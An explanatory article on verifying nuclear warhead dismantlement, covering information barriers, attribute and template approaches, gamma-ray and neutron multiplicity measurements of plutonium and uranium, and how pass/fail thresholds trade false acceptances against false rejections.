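# Attribute verification and template matching for authenticating nuclear warheads

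## The problem of authenticating a warhead without seeing inside it

Warhead authentication means confirming, by measurement, that an item a state presents as a nuclear warhead really is one. In a disarmament inspection, the state that owns the item, called the host, declares that a sealed container at a storage or dismantlement site holds a warhead due for dismantlement, and an inspector has to decide whether to accept the declaration. She may place a radiation detector beside the container, but she may not open it, make an X-ray image of it or read the detector's raw output, because any of these could reveal how the weapon works. If she accepts the item, the host dismantles it under a secure chain of custody and counts it towards its treaty obligations. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson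 and Danagoulian, 2018) describes this sequence and the apparent paradox that the best proof that the item is a warhead is its design, which the host must keep secret.

Even basic facts about a warhead, such as which materials it contains and how much of each, are sensitive. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) cites a widely held view that disclosing them would breach Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bar nuclear-armed members from helping others acquire nuclear weapons and bar the other members from accepting such help. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a state may also lose confidence in its own deterrent if an adversary can model its weapons precisely.

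### Why treaties counted missiles and bombers

For decades the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, avoided the problem by limiting the vehicles that carry warheads. Missiles and bombers are fairly easy to observe, and negotiators treated their number as a reasonable proxy for how many weapons a country could deliver. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, but Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, note that it had no provision for monitoring the warheads. The START I treaty of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile and bomber, so inspectors could count the carriers and multiply.

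New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, went further. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each shell can carry only one warhead. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the shells as long as their number remained evident. Inspectors assumed that each covered shape was a warhead. This did little harm under a ceiling on deployed weapons, because a dummy would have counted against the side that deployed it. Credit for dismantlement reverses the incentive, because a host that hands over a dummy can get credit for a warhead it has kept.

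The treaty also left many warheads uncounted. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, and a warhead stopped counting once its owner removed it from a deployed launcher. Kowitt and colleagues report that the last data exchanges gave a combined 2,893 deployed warheads for the two countries. That figure excludes strategic warheads in storage, short-range weapons and retired warheads. A future treaty might limit all of these, and inspectors would then have no missile or bomber to count in place of the warheads.

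No such treaty is in sight. Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) describes the treaty after that as a "hollow shell". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

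No arms control agreement has yet used measurements of a warhead to verify its dismantlement. Fuller, in *Verification on the Road to Zero*, writes that past agreements dealt with warheads "only in the margins". His precedents include neutron measurements on Russian SS-25 missiles in support of the INF Treaty, which were the first use of radiation detectors in this field. American and Russian specialists later used far more intrusive equipment in mock inspections of real classified warhead items, but they did so as joint research. Few instruments from that period got past the prototype stage. Fuller expects governments to hesitate to base a treaty on unproven devices, and that hesitation leaves few opportunities to prove them.

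### What comes out of the container

A warhead constantly gives off radiation from its fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This material is plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or both. Each is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons.

Weapon designers want plutonium-239, but it always comes with some plutonium-240, because plutonium-239 in a reactor sometimes captures a neutron without splitting. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up. The isotopic ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is therefore low in weapon-grade plutonium and higher in plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel. Highly enriched uranium is uranium in which enrichment has raised the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 per cent to 20 per cent or more.

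All these isotopes are radioactive. When a nucleus decays, the remaining nucleus often releases surplus energy as gamma rays, which are penetrating radiation similar to X-rays. Each isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies, so an instrument that sorts them by energy can tell plutonium-239 from plutonium-240. Neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, whose nuclei occasionally split spontaneously and release them. Plutonium-239 does this far more rarely, and uranium-235 emits hardly any neutrons on its own.

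Shielding changes the radiation that reaches the detector. Dense materials such as lead absorb gamma rays, especially low-energy ones, while hydrogen-rich materials such as plastic slow neutrons until other nuclei can capture them. The weapon's own parts and the container wall also act as shielding. Plutonium's more energetic gamma rays get through well enough to be detected, but uranium-235 is harder to detect. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that other weapon materials readily absorb its low-energy gamma rays, and that an inspector may need an external radiation source to provoke fissions and produce a usable signal.

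The same radiation carries information about the design, because its energies and intensities depend on how much of each isotope is present and what material the radiation passes through. Governments have disclosed little about those quantities. The United States has declassified the fact that each of its plutonium-bearing pits (the fissile core of a weapon's first stage) contains at least 500 grams of plutonium, and that 4 kilograms would hypothetically be enough for one explosive device.

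### Rejecting hoaxes, accepting warheads, protecting the design

An authentication method must reject every hoax, accept every genuine item and reveal nothing about the design. Vavrek and colleagues call these requirements soundness, completeness and information security. They also distinguish two kinds of hoax. An isotopic hoax uses the wrong material. For example, the host might copy the shape of a plutonium component in reactor-grade plutonium, which is less valuable, and keep the weapon-grade original. A geometric hoax has the right isotopes in the right amounts, but in an arrangement that could not work as a weapon, such as rough slabs of plutonium in place of precisely engineered shells. The host would have to give up real fissile material for a geometric hoax, but would keep the finished weapon.

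If an inspector accepts a hoax as genuine (a false acceptance), a cheating host can keep a warhead that is recorded as destroyed under the treaty. If the inspector rejects a genuine item (a false rejection), an honest host comes under suspicion and has no easy way to clear itself, because opening the container would reveal the design. The term "false positive" is ambiguous here, since a positive result could mean that the instrument detected either a warhead or a hoax.

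The demands conflict in practice. Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same warhead never agree exactly, and a test strict enough to catch subtle hoaxes will also fail some genuine items. A longer measurement reduces both errors but also collects more data about the item, which the host wants to prevent.

Fuller asks how much of this testing is necessary. He notes that existing treaties do not define "nuclear warhead" very precisely. For the period when hundreds of warheads remain, he tentatively proposes a minimal definition, under which a warhead is any compact configuration that contains a significant amount of fissile material and that the host declares to be a warhead. If inspectors could confirm an item's provenance, for instance by following it from a deployed missile, they would arguably not need to test its design. Fuller assumes that a host has no important reason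 to claim more warheads than it owns. This seems sound when a host declares its total stocks, but weaker when it earns credit for each item destroyed. Measurement matters most for items whose provenance nobody can confirm, which Fuller says need focused study.

Authentication also covers only the item in the room, and no instrument can remove that limit. A host that never declared some of its warheads has no need to build a hoax. Fuller considers establishing the true size of an arsenal arguably the hardest problem in the field.

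### The information barrier

A radiation measurement detailed enough to expose a good hoax will normally also record secrets. The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that processes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a result both sides have agreed to release, which in most designs is a pass or a fail. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets two criteria for a barrier: no classified information may reach the inspector, and the inspector must be convinced that the display accurately represents the measurement. Meeting the second criterion requires checking the instrument, which is called equipment authentication and is distinct from authenticating the warhead.

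The host fears that a hidden function in the software, or a side channel its engineers overlooked, could leak the raw data, while the inspector worries that the display is rigged, with a trapdoor that produces a pass whenever the host wants one. Measures that reassure one party tend to alarm the other. A working group set up by the US Departments of Defense and Energy in 1998 listed ten design elements for an information barrier. One was "host supply", under which the host has the last private possession of the equipment before anyone uses it on a warhead. This protects the host against an implanted transmitter, but it also gives the host time alone with the equipment. If the host then insists that the equipment stay in its country after use, the inspector cannot take it home and dismantle it to look for tampering. Fuller calls equipment authentication the major unresolved issue with information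 barriers.

Proving that an information barrier has no hidden functions remains an unsolved problem. Modern chips contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever satisfactorily prove such a device free of hidden functions. Kowitt and colleagues built a simpler barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, with no digital logic, in which only 15 parts carry the raw detector signal. An inspector can X-ray parts this large or test samples to destruction. The team concedes that someone could still substitute a malicious part at the factory or in shipping, and it leaves the certification procedure to later work. Other researchers try to avoid needing a barrier by designing measurements that never record the secret data.

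### Attributes and templates

A pass or fail result requires a rule, and there are two main kinds. In the attribute approach, the parties agree on characteristics that a warhead should have and a threshold for each, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The instrument measures the item, compares each value with its threshold behind the information barrier, and reports which tests the item passed. The parties can check the instrument on unclassified plutonium samples, and nobody has to store secret data between inspections. However, Yan and Glaser note that attributes cannot identify the type of weapon. If the list of attributes is incomplete, an object could also pass every test without being a warhead, and the choice of attributes may hint at secret information.

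In the template approach, the inspector compares each item with a reference item of the same type, a warhead or component that both sides accept as genuine. An instrument records the reference item's radiation signature as the template, then tests whether the signature of each later item matches it within the expected random variation. The instrument does not need to determine how much plutonium is present. The template is normally secret too, so the parties need a barrier around the comparison and a safe way to store the template between inspections. They also need grounds for believing that the reference item is genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile.

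A landlord checking a returned key has the same choice. She can check that it is brass, about six centimetres long and the right weight, but an uncut blank would also pass. Or she can hold it against a key that she knows opens the door and see whether every notch lines up. She can do this without measuring the notches, so she doesn't create a record that someone could use to cut a copy. But if her reference key is for a different door, she will accept copies of the wrong key and reject the right one.

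## How warhead attributes are measured

*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how scientists at Los Alamos tested six attributes of a plutonium pit in front of a Russian delegation in August 2000. The six were the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass, its age, the absence of plutonium oxide, and symmetry. *Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting* (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2000) lists the accuracy needed from an instrument planned for a Russian storage site. The instrument should detect plutonium-239 with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, measure the isotopic ratio to within 5 per cent, and come within 10 per cent of the true mass nine times out of ten.

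Laboratories routinely get better measurements from familiar samples because they know the rough shape and packaging and can calibrate the detector on similar objects. An inspector has neither advantage, because the warhead's shape is secret and calibration would require other warheads. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys the available methods with this difficulty in mind and favours those that need few assumptions about the item and no calibration on weapon-like samples.

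### Presence and isotopic ratio

A gamma-ray detector produces a spectrum in which each isotope has peaks at particular energies, measured in thousands of electronvolts (keV). To establish that plutonium is present, software looks for several plutonium-239 peaks and tests whether they rise above the background by more than chance would explain. Thick shielding can hide these peaks. Lead emits X-rays when gamma rays strike it, so the spectrum may show that lead is there, but strong lead peaks without plutonium peaks could mean either that the container holds no plutonium or that the lead is hiding it.

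For the isotopic ratio, the instrument has to compare a plutonium-240 peak with a plutonium-239 peak. Plutonium-239 has many gamma lines, but plutonium-240 has only three significant ones, at 104.2, 160.3 and 642.4 keV. Each has plutonium-239 lines close by, and for the line at 642.4 keV these lie at 640.0 and 645.9 keV. The calculation is then short:

N₂₄₀ / N₂₃₉ = (A₂₄₀ / A₂₃₉) × (p₂₃₉ / p₂₄₀)

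Here N is the number of atoms of each isotope, A is the area of its peak, and p is the known probability per second that one atom emits a gamma ray at the peak's energy. Normally the formula would also include the detector's efficiency and the fraction of rays that shielding absorbs, both of which vary with energy. But they hardly change over a gap of 2.4 keV, so they cancel, and the inspector does not need to know what lies between the plutonium and the detector.

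The lines are also hard to tell apart because they are so close together. Americium-241, which builds up in ageing plutonium, adds a line at 641.5 keV, less than 1 keV from that of plutonium-240. A common sodium iodide detector spreads each line over 40 keV or more at this energy and would merge them into one hump. A high-purity germanium detector, which must run at very low temperature, narrows each peak to between 1 and 2 keV. The peaks still overlap, so a program must fit all three together to work out each one's share.

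Shielding explains the preference for the lines near 640 keV over those at lower energies. Göttsche and Kirchner give the half-value thickness, the depth of material that stops half of the gamma rays, for three metals:

| Metal | At 150 keV | At 600 keV | At 4,000 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 0.1 mm | 2.4 mm | 7.9 mm |
| Uranium | 0.1 mm | 2.6 mm | 8.3 mm |
| Lead | 0.3 mm | 5.2 mm | 14.7 mm |

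A 2 mm layer of lead lets through about 1 per cent of gamma rays at 150 keV but more than three-quarters at 600 keV. Göttsche and Kirchner saw this effect in measurements of 12.5 g of weapon-grade plutonium metal (95.4 per cent plutonium-239 and 4.5 per cent plutonium-240) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. With 2 mm of lead in front of the sample, they could not easily evaluate any plutonium peak below 170 keV after 2,000 seconds, but the peaks appeared when the lead was removed. The whole group of peaks near 640 keV remained visible through the lead, although the small sample gave few counts.

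The same sample was also measured in an AT-400, a container suited to weapon components that has two thin steel shells separated by 7 cm of polyurethane foam. Some of the low-energy plutonium peaks were still easy to identify in a 12,000-second measurement with the detector further away. However, the container's inner steel vessel was missing, and Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a little more shielding could spoil the analysis at those energies. They consider the 640 keV method robust for this kind of container.

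Its main weakness is that plutonium absorbs much of its own gamma radiation, as the table shows. Even along the shortest path to the surface, only half of the gamma rays emitted at a depth of 2.4 mm escape, and only about 6 per cent escape from 1 cm. The measured ratio therefore describes the outer few millimetres. This is not a problem if the plutonium has the same composition throughout, but if the composition changes with depth, or if uranium covers part of the plutonium, the result can differ from the average for the whole piece, and the spectrum alone may not reveal the difference.

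### Mass

Gamma rays can set only a lower limit on the mass, because the metal absorbs most of the gamma rays emitted in its interior. Sandia National Laboratories built an instrument that calculates this limit by treating the plutonium as if it absorbed none of its own radiation. For a solid ball containing 2,230 g of plutonium-239, it estimated 290 g. Such a ball is about 6 cm across, some 25 times the thickness that halves the intensity of 600 keV gamma rays. The parties would have to set the threshold far below the real mass, and Göttsche and Kirchner point out that the size of the underestimate depends strongly on the plutonium's shape, which the inspector does not know.

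Neutrons escape from dense metal much more easily than gamma rays do. Plutonium-240 emits about 1,020 neutrons per gram per second through spontaneous fission, so a neutron count would give its mass if there were no other source. But some neutrons split other nuclei on their way out, mostly plutonium-239, and each of these induced fissions releases more neutrons. This multiplication depends on the amount and arrangement of the metal. In plutonium oxide, alpha particles from decaying plutonium also strike oxygen nuclei and knock neutrons out of them. The same total count could therefore come from a large mass with little multiplication, a smaller mass with more, or oxide.

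Neutron multiplicity counting separates these contributions by timing. A spontaneous fission releases its neutrons almost simultaneously. *Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting* (Ensslin, Harker and colleagues, 1998), a Los Alamos manual, gives the distribution for plutonium-240: about 7 per cent of fissions release no neutrons, 23 per cent release one, 33 per cent release two, and the rest release three or more. Neutrons produced by alpha particles emerge singly. Induced fissions enlarge the burst that started them.

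The counter surrounds the item with tubes of helium-3 gas embedded in polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons, which makes the helium more likely to capture them, and each capture produces an electrical pulse. After a pulse, the electronics count any others that arrive within a short window, usually of 32 to 64 microseconds. Unrelated neutrons sometimes arrive in the same window, so the electronics also count pulses in windows opened at random times and subtract them. The analysis gives three rates: singles (S), the rate of all neutrons counted; doubles (D), the rate of related pairs; and triples (T), the rate of related groups of three.

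There are also three unknowns. F is the number of spontaneous fissions per second, M is the factor by which induced fissions multiply the neutrons leaving the item, and α is the number of neutrons from alpha particles for each neutron from spontaneous fission. The equations that connect them, with the nuclear data filled in, are:

S = 2.154 ε F M (1 + α)

D = ½ ε² g₂ F M² [3.789 + 17.75 k (1 + α)]

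T = ⅙ ε³ g₃ F M³ [5.211 + k (93.7 + 37.3 (1 + α)) + 438.8 k² (1 + α)]

where k = (M − 1) / 2.163.

The efficiency ε is the fraction of neutrons that the counter detects, and g₂ and g₃ are the fractions of pairs and triples that fall within the time window. Operators determine all three in advance with a calibration source. The numerical constants follow from the average yields of neutrons, pairs and triples per fission in the ASTM standard C1500 (2002). For example, 2.154 is the average number of neutrons from one spontaneous fission of plutonium-240.

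The equations can separate the unknowns because each one changes the singles, doubles and triples rates in different proportions. Doubling the amount of plutonium-240, with M and α unchanged, doubles all three rates. Raising α from 0 to 1 in a sample with no multiplication doubles the singles and leaves the doubles and triples unchanged. Raising M from 1 to 1.5 in pure metal increases the singles by half, but multiplies the doubles by about 4.7 and the triples by about 38. Ritter (2021), in *Fissile Material Detection using Neutron Coincidence Counters*, explains that an analyst using singles alone must already know the sample very well. Adding doubles still requires calibration curves, which a full multiplicity measurement can in theory do without.

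Once the instrument has F, it can calculate a mass. Plutonium-238 and plutonium-242 also undergo spontaneous fission, so the result is an "effective" mass, the amount of plutonium-240 that would produce the same rate of pairs as all three isotopes together. Ensslin and colleagues give the formula:

effective Pu-240 = 2.52 × Pu-238 + Pu-240 + 1.68 × Pu-242

The total mass of plutonium then follows from the fractions f of each isotope, which come from the gamma-ray measurement or from the host's records:

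total Pu = effective Pu-240 / (2.52 f₂₃₈ + f₂₄₀ + 1.68 f₂₄₂)

The coefficients are based on nuclear data and have uncertainties. In *Calculation of the Pu-240-eff Coefficients for Neutron Correlation Counting*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) traced how these uncertainties affect the plutonium mass. These uncertainties matter little for weapon-grade material, which contains very little plutonium-238 or plutonium-242.

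Suppose the neutron counter measures an effective plutonium-240 mass of 150 g, and the gamma rays show that 6 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-240. If the other even-numbered isotopes are negligible, the total plutonium mass is 150 g divided by 0.06, or 2.5 kg. An error in the isotopic measurement changes the calculated mass: a reading of 5.7 per cent would give 2.63 kg. Errors can also arise because the neutrons come from the whole volume of the metal, while the gamma rays come from its outer layer. If the surface had 6 per cent plutonium-240 but the average for the whole piece was 10 per cent, the calculated mass would still be 2.5 kg, although the true mass was 1.5 kg.

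Multiplicity counting is a mature technique for nuclear accounting. *Nondestructive Assay of Nuclear Materials for Safeguards and Security* (Geist, Santi and Swinhoe, 2024), the second edition of a standard manual, gives it its own chapter. Savannah River National Laboratory (2025) recharacterised two counters after more than 20 years and measured the plutonium-240 mass of pure plutonium samples to within 2 per cent. The deviation was about 8 per cent for a mixed-oxide sample.

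A weapon component is harder to measure than these samples. The equations assume that every neutron has the same chance of being detected and the same chance of causing a fission, as if the item were a single point. In a large piece of metal, a neutron from the centre passes through more plutonium than one from the edge, so it is more likely to split a nucleus. In *Inventory Verification Measurements Using Neutron Multiplicity Counting*, Ensslin, Foster and colleagues (1998) had to correct their results on large plutonium samples for uneven multiplication and for shifts in neutron energy. An inspector who does not know the item's shape would have difficulty choosing such corrections.

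The container also changes the count. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2 kg plutonium sphere inside a 9975 container, which has nearly 12 cm of fibreboard and 1.6 cm of lead. The count rate was 33 per cent higher than for the bare sphere. The fibreboard slowed the neutrons before they reached the detector, which made them easier to capture, and scattered some back into the plutonium, where they caused more fissions. Adding 5 per cent boron, which absorbs slow neutrons, to the fibreboard reduced the increase to 22 per cent. The error in the calculated mass may differ from the change in count rate, but both increases are large compared with a 10 per cent accuracy target. For a component in storage, the host can address this by disclosing the container's design or supplying an empty container for calibration. In an assembled warhead, however, the surrounding materials are themselves secret,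 and Göttsche and Kirchner conclude that no quantitative attribute measurement is robust without enough information about the shielding.

The efficiency of a multiplicity counter, the fraction of neutrons it detects, limits how quickly it can finish a measurement. A counter that detects half of all neutrons will detect all three neutrons of a triple only one time in eight, while one that detects a tenth will do so one time in a thousand. Designers therefore aim for an efficiency of 40 to 60 per cent, which typically gives good precision on triples in 15 to 30 minutes. A cavity large enough for a weapon container makes uniform, efficient detection harder.

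Scintillators flash when a fast neutron strikes them and need no plastic to slow it first. They also time neutrons more precisely, so fewer unrelated neutrons fall in the same time window. But a neutron can scatter from one scintillator into another and register twice, like a pair of neutrons. When Göttsche and Kirchner wrote, nobody had calculated a mass from scintillator data with the three equations alone. The existing method relied on calibration with plutonium pieces similar to the item in shape, density and composition.

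### Age

The age of plutonium is the time since its last chemical purification, as *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* defines it. Reactor-produced plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, after which it starts to accumulate again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms, then, neglecting the americium's own much slower decay, the age is:

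t = 20.6 years × ln(1 + R)

Equal numbers of the two kinds of atom, for instance, mean an age of one half-life, 14.3 years. A germanium detector can measure R from the gamma rays of the two decay chains, much as it measures the isotopic ratio. Shielding causes a similar problem, and the measurement again covers only the outer layer of the metal.

The formula assumes that the plutonium was purified only once, that this removed all the americium, and that the plutonium has not been mixed since. If somebody mixes plutonium purified 28.6 years ago with an equal amount of fresh plutonium of the same original composition, the formula gives an age of just under 10 years, which is wrong for both batches. Repurifying old plutonium resets its measured age to zero. Pietrykowski and Scott (2024), in *Age Dating of Repurified and Mixed Plutonium Using Machine Learning*, expect both practices to become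 more likely as stockpiles age, and write that existing dating techniques do not handle them adequately. Ordinary maintenance could therefore give a genuine pit a misleading measured age.

### Absence of oxide, and symmetry

Pits are made of metal, whereas much of the plutonium in civil stores is oxide powder. Multiplicity counting can test for oxide without an extra measurement, because α is one of the three unknowns it solves for. α is close to zero in clean metal, but in oxide the neutrons that alpha particles release can be about as numerous as those from spontaneous fission. Fluorine and beryllium also release neutrons when alpha particles hit them, so a raised α shows that a light element is in close contact with the plutonium, though not necessarily oxygen. A high α also makes the mass less certain, because the extra single neutrons produce more accidental triples.

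A gamma-ray test for plutonium oxide can look for the 871 keV line that excited oxygen-17 nuclei emit. But alpha particles that strike nitrogen turn some of it into excited oxygen-17, so plutonium surrounded by nitrogen gas can produce the line without containing any oxide.

The symmetry test compares neutron counts from detectors placed in a ring around the item. A component that is symmetrical about its vertical axis and stands exactly at the centre should give equal counts all round, apart from random variation. A symmetrical component can appear asymmetrical if it is off centre. If a small source stands 2 cm off centre in a ring of detectors with a radius of 30 cm, the inverse-square law gives the nearest detector about 15 per cent more neutrons than it would receive from a centred source, and the farthest about 12 per cent fewer. Uneven packing material has a similar effect. The agreed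 tolerance has to allow for these errors, but a looser tolerance lets more irregular objects pass. Even a perfect result reveals little about the design, because a sphere, a hollow shell, a solid cylinder and a stack of discs are all symmetrical about an axis.

### Why uranium is harder

The strongest useful gamma line of uranium-235 is at 185.7 keV, and three weaker ones lie between 143 and 206 keV. At these energies, a fraction of a millimetre of uranium or lead stops half of the rays. The lead in a 9975 container is dozens of times that thickness, so essentially none of the rays reach a detector outside. Even without a container, the gamma rays provide information about only a thin outer layer of the metal.

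Measuring enrichment also requires measuring uranium-238, which has no strong gamma line. Analysts use the 1,001 keV line of its short-lived decay product, protactinium-234m. This line penetrates shielding well, but it is weak in highly enriched uranium, which contains little uranium-238. It is also far in energy from the uranium-235 line, so shielding weakens the two lines by very different amounts. These effects don't cancel as they do in the plutonium ratio, so software has to estimate the absorption at each energy from other peaks of the same isotopes.

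Los Alamos tested this approach on uranium samples of 200 g and 1 kg behind 22 cm of polyethylene. The plastic absorbed 94 per cent of the 185.7 keV gamma rays and 76 per cent of those at 1,001 keV, but most of the true enrichments still fell within three standard deviations of the measured ones. But polyethylene is a poor gamma shield, and Göttsche and Kirchner do not consider the method robust for an item inside a warhead or a storage container.

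Uranium-235 emits too few neutrons for passive neutron counting to be an alternative. It emits about 0.0003 neutrons per gram per second, so 10 kg emits about three per second, whereas the 2.5 kg of plutonium in the earlier example emits about 150,000 per second from spontaneous fission alone. Active methods instead send neutrons into the item and count those released by the resulting fissions. If an item emits almost no neutrons on its own but does so when irradiated, it probably contains uranium. If plutonium is also present, the instrument first measures the plutonium passively, then checks whether the active response is larger than the plutonium alone would produce.

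Measurements with two neutron sources of different energies could, in principle, give the uranium's enrichment and mass. An americium-lithium source produces neutrons with an average energy of about 300,000 electronvolts, enough to split uranium-235 but too little to split much uranium-238. A deuterium-tritium generator, which fuses two heavy forms of hydrogen, produces neutrons of 14 million electronvolts, which split both. The response to the first source gives the uranium-235 mass. The analyst then subtracts uranium-235's contribution from the second response and attributes the remainder to uranium-238.

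Both calculations require the analyst to know how many source neutrons reach each part of the uranium, and at what energy. The foam in a container, or the high explosive in an assembled warhead, slows neutrons on their way in. Very slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely to split uranium-235 than fast ones, so the outer layer absorbs most of them and the interior contributes too little to the signal. The size of this effect depends on the item's shape. Laboratories usually correct for it by calibrating on similar samples, which an inspector would not have.

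Precise measurement is also difficult. Göttsche and Kirchner report that the most efficient counter of its kind needed about 1 kg of uranium-235 to reach a precision of 1 per cent in 1,000 seconds, and that a more widely used model needed 4 kg. A counter with a cavity large enough for a weapon container would probably be less efficient than either. They concluded that active neutron methods could show that uranium is present behind moderate shielding, but that using them to measure enrichment and mass was still at an early stage.

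### A portable resonance measurement

A newer active method, neutron resonance transmission analysis, measures the isotopes of uranium and plutonium without relying on their gamma rays. A pulsed source sends neutrons of many energies through the item to a detector on the far side. Each isotope absorbs or scatters neutrons very strongly at certain energies, called resonances, which leaves dips in the transmitted spectrum. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so each neutron's arrival time after the pulse gives its energy.

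Laboratories usually measure neutron resonance transmission with long beam lines that no inspector could bring to a weapons site. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, shortened the flight path to 2 metres. They used a commercial deuterium-tritium generator, with lead around it to increase the number of neutrons and polyethylene to slow them to between 1 and 100 electronvolts (eV). A 1 eV neutron travels 2 metres in about 145 microseconds, and a 100 eV neutron in about 14.5. The spread of the neutron pulse blurs these times, so the team tuned the generator to reduce the pulse's standard deviation to 0.6 microseconds.

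They measured a plate of depleted uranium, a foil of about 103 g of highly enriched uranium in a plastic holder, and reactor-grade plutonium in a steel case that also contained tantalum. For each one they collected data for an hour with the target in place and an hour without it, using matching empty casings where needed. The expected dips appeared, including those of uranium-238 at 6.7, 20.8 and 36.7 eV, uranium-235 at 3.6 and 8.8 eV, and plutonium-239 at 7.8 eV. The team then fitted the spectra of the enriched uranium and the plutonium to calculate how much of each isotope was present:

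| Isotope | Measured share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 94.6 ± 4.8% | 93.2% |
| Uranium-238 | 4.3 ± 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Plutonium-239 | 77.0 ± 5.7% | 80.7% |
| Plutonium-240 | 23.0 ± 1.4% | 18.5% |

The method correctly identified the first material as highly enriched uranium and the second as reactor-grade plutonium. Zalavadia and colleagues describe the plutonium composition as accurate to within 6 per cent. That holds for plutonium-239, but the measured plutonium-240 share is about a quarter too high, an error more than three times the stated uncertainty. The isotopic ratio was measured as 0.30, but its true value is 0.23, so the result is far outside the 5 per cent accuracy that Kouzes and Geelhood listed. The fit also underestimated the total uranium mass by about 25 per cent. Hydrogen in the foil's plastic holder scattered neutrons and blurred their arrival times, which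 may partly explain the errors.

The targets were also much easier to measure than a weapon. They were thin and stood directly in the beam, and the team worked in a large, nearly empty hall built to keep scattered neutrons away from the detector. Zalavadia and colleagues say they still need to test realistic shapes and find the greatest thickness the method can handle. They expect a stronger generator with shorter pulses to make the energy measurement more precise, and a more compact detector to reduce the shielding to nearly half its current size and weight. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explores another use of resonances, comparing an item with a reference item.

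### High explosive

An assembled warhead also contains high explosive, which compresses the pit, and one American attribute project added the mass of explosive to its list. Explosives consist mainly of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which give off no useful radiation, so an instrument again needs an outside source of neutrons. A hydrogen nucleus that captures a slow neutron emits a gamma ray of 2.2 million electronvolts, and nitrogen emits several, up to 10.8 million. *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements*, a bibliography from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists work from Oak Ridge that combines neutron timing with gamma-ray spectra to look for explosives. Packaging can confuse the result, since plastics are rich in hydrogen and the polyurethane foam in an AT-400 container also contains nitrogen. The test applies only before dismantlement, because a pit separated from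 its warhead should have no explosive around it.

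## Setting thresholds, and the attribute systems that were demonstrated

An attribute instrument's measurements have to be turned into a pass-or-fail result for the inspector. Before the first inspection, the host and the inspector must agree on a limit for each attribute, a rule for combining the separate results, and an allowance for measurement error. They can't judge close results afterwards because the information barrier hides the readings.

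### From readings to a verdict

Suppose the plutonium limit is 2 kg and the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the true mass. An item that contains 2.1 kg meets the limit. But its readings scatter around 2.1 kg with a standard deviation of 0.105 kg, so about 17 per cent of them fall below 2 kg and the instrument rejects a genuine item. An item with 1.9 kg should fail, yet it passes about 15 per cent of the time. The parties could require a different reading for a pass, with these results:

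| True mass | Chance of passing if the reading must exceed 1.8 kg | 2.0 kg | 2.2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 kg | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 kg | 99.8% | 83% | 17% |
| 2.4 kg | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A margin below the limit protects the honest host from false rejections but lets most of the 1.9 kg items through, and a margin above it does the reverse. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, leaves the choice between these errors to political and operational judgement in each case.

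Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. The average of four independent readings has half the scatter of one, which would cut the false rejections of the 2.1 kg item from 17 per cent to about 3 per cent. Shielding that shifts every reading in the same direction would shift the average too. The simplest remedy is to set the limit well away from the values of the items that have to pass. With a 5 per cent error and a 2 kg limit, an item needs about 2.37 kg of plutonium for the instrument to wrongly reject it only once in a thousand measurements.

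The usual rule is that an item must pass the test for every attribute, so each added test increases false rejections. If each of six independent tests wrongly fails 1 per cent of genuine items, about 6 per cent of genuine items will fail at least one. Allowing one failure would reduce false rejections to about 0.15 per cent, but it would also let through reactor-grade plutonium that passed the other five tests.

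In practice the tests are not independent. If the plutonium-240 reading is too low, the material looks closer to weapon grade and its calculated mass is too high, so a single error makes the material more likely to pass both tests.

### What a limit has to satisfy

Johnson, who worked at Los Alamos, compares the attribute approach to calling something a duck because it looks, walks and quacks like one. He gives four criteria for an attribute. It should help separate items the agreement covers from those it excludes, and an instrument should be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The parties must also be able to discuss it, which they cannot do if its existence is secret, and the measurement should collect as little sensitive information as possible.

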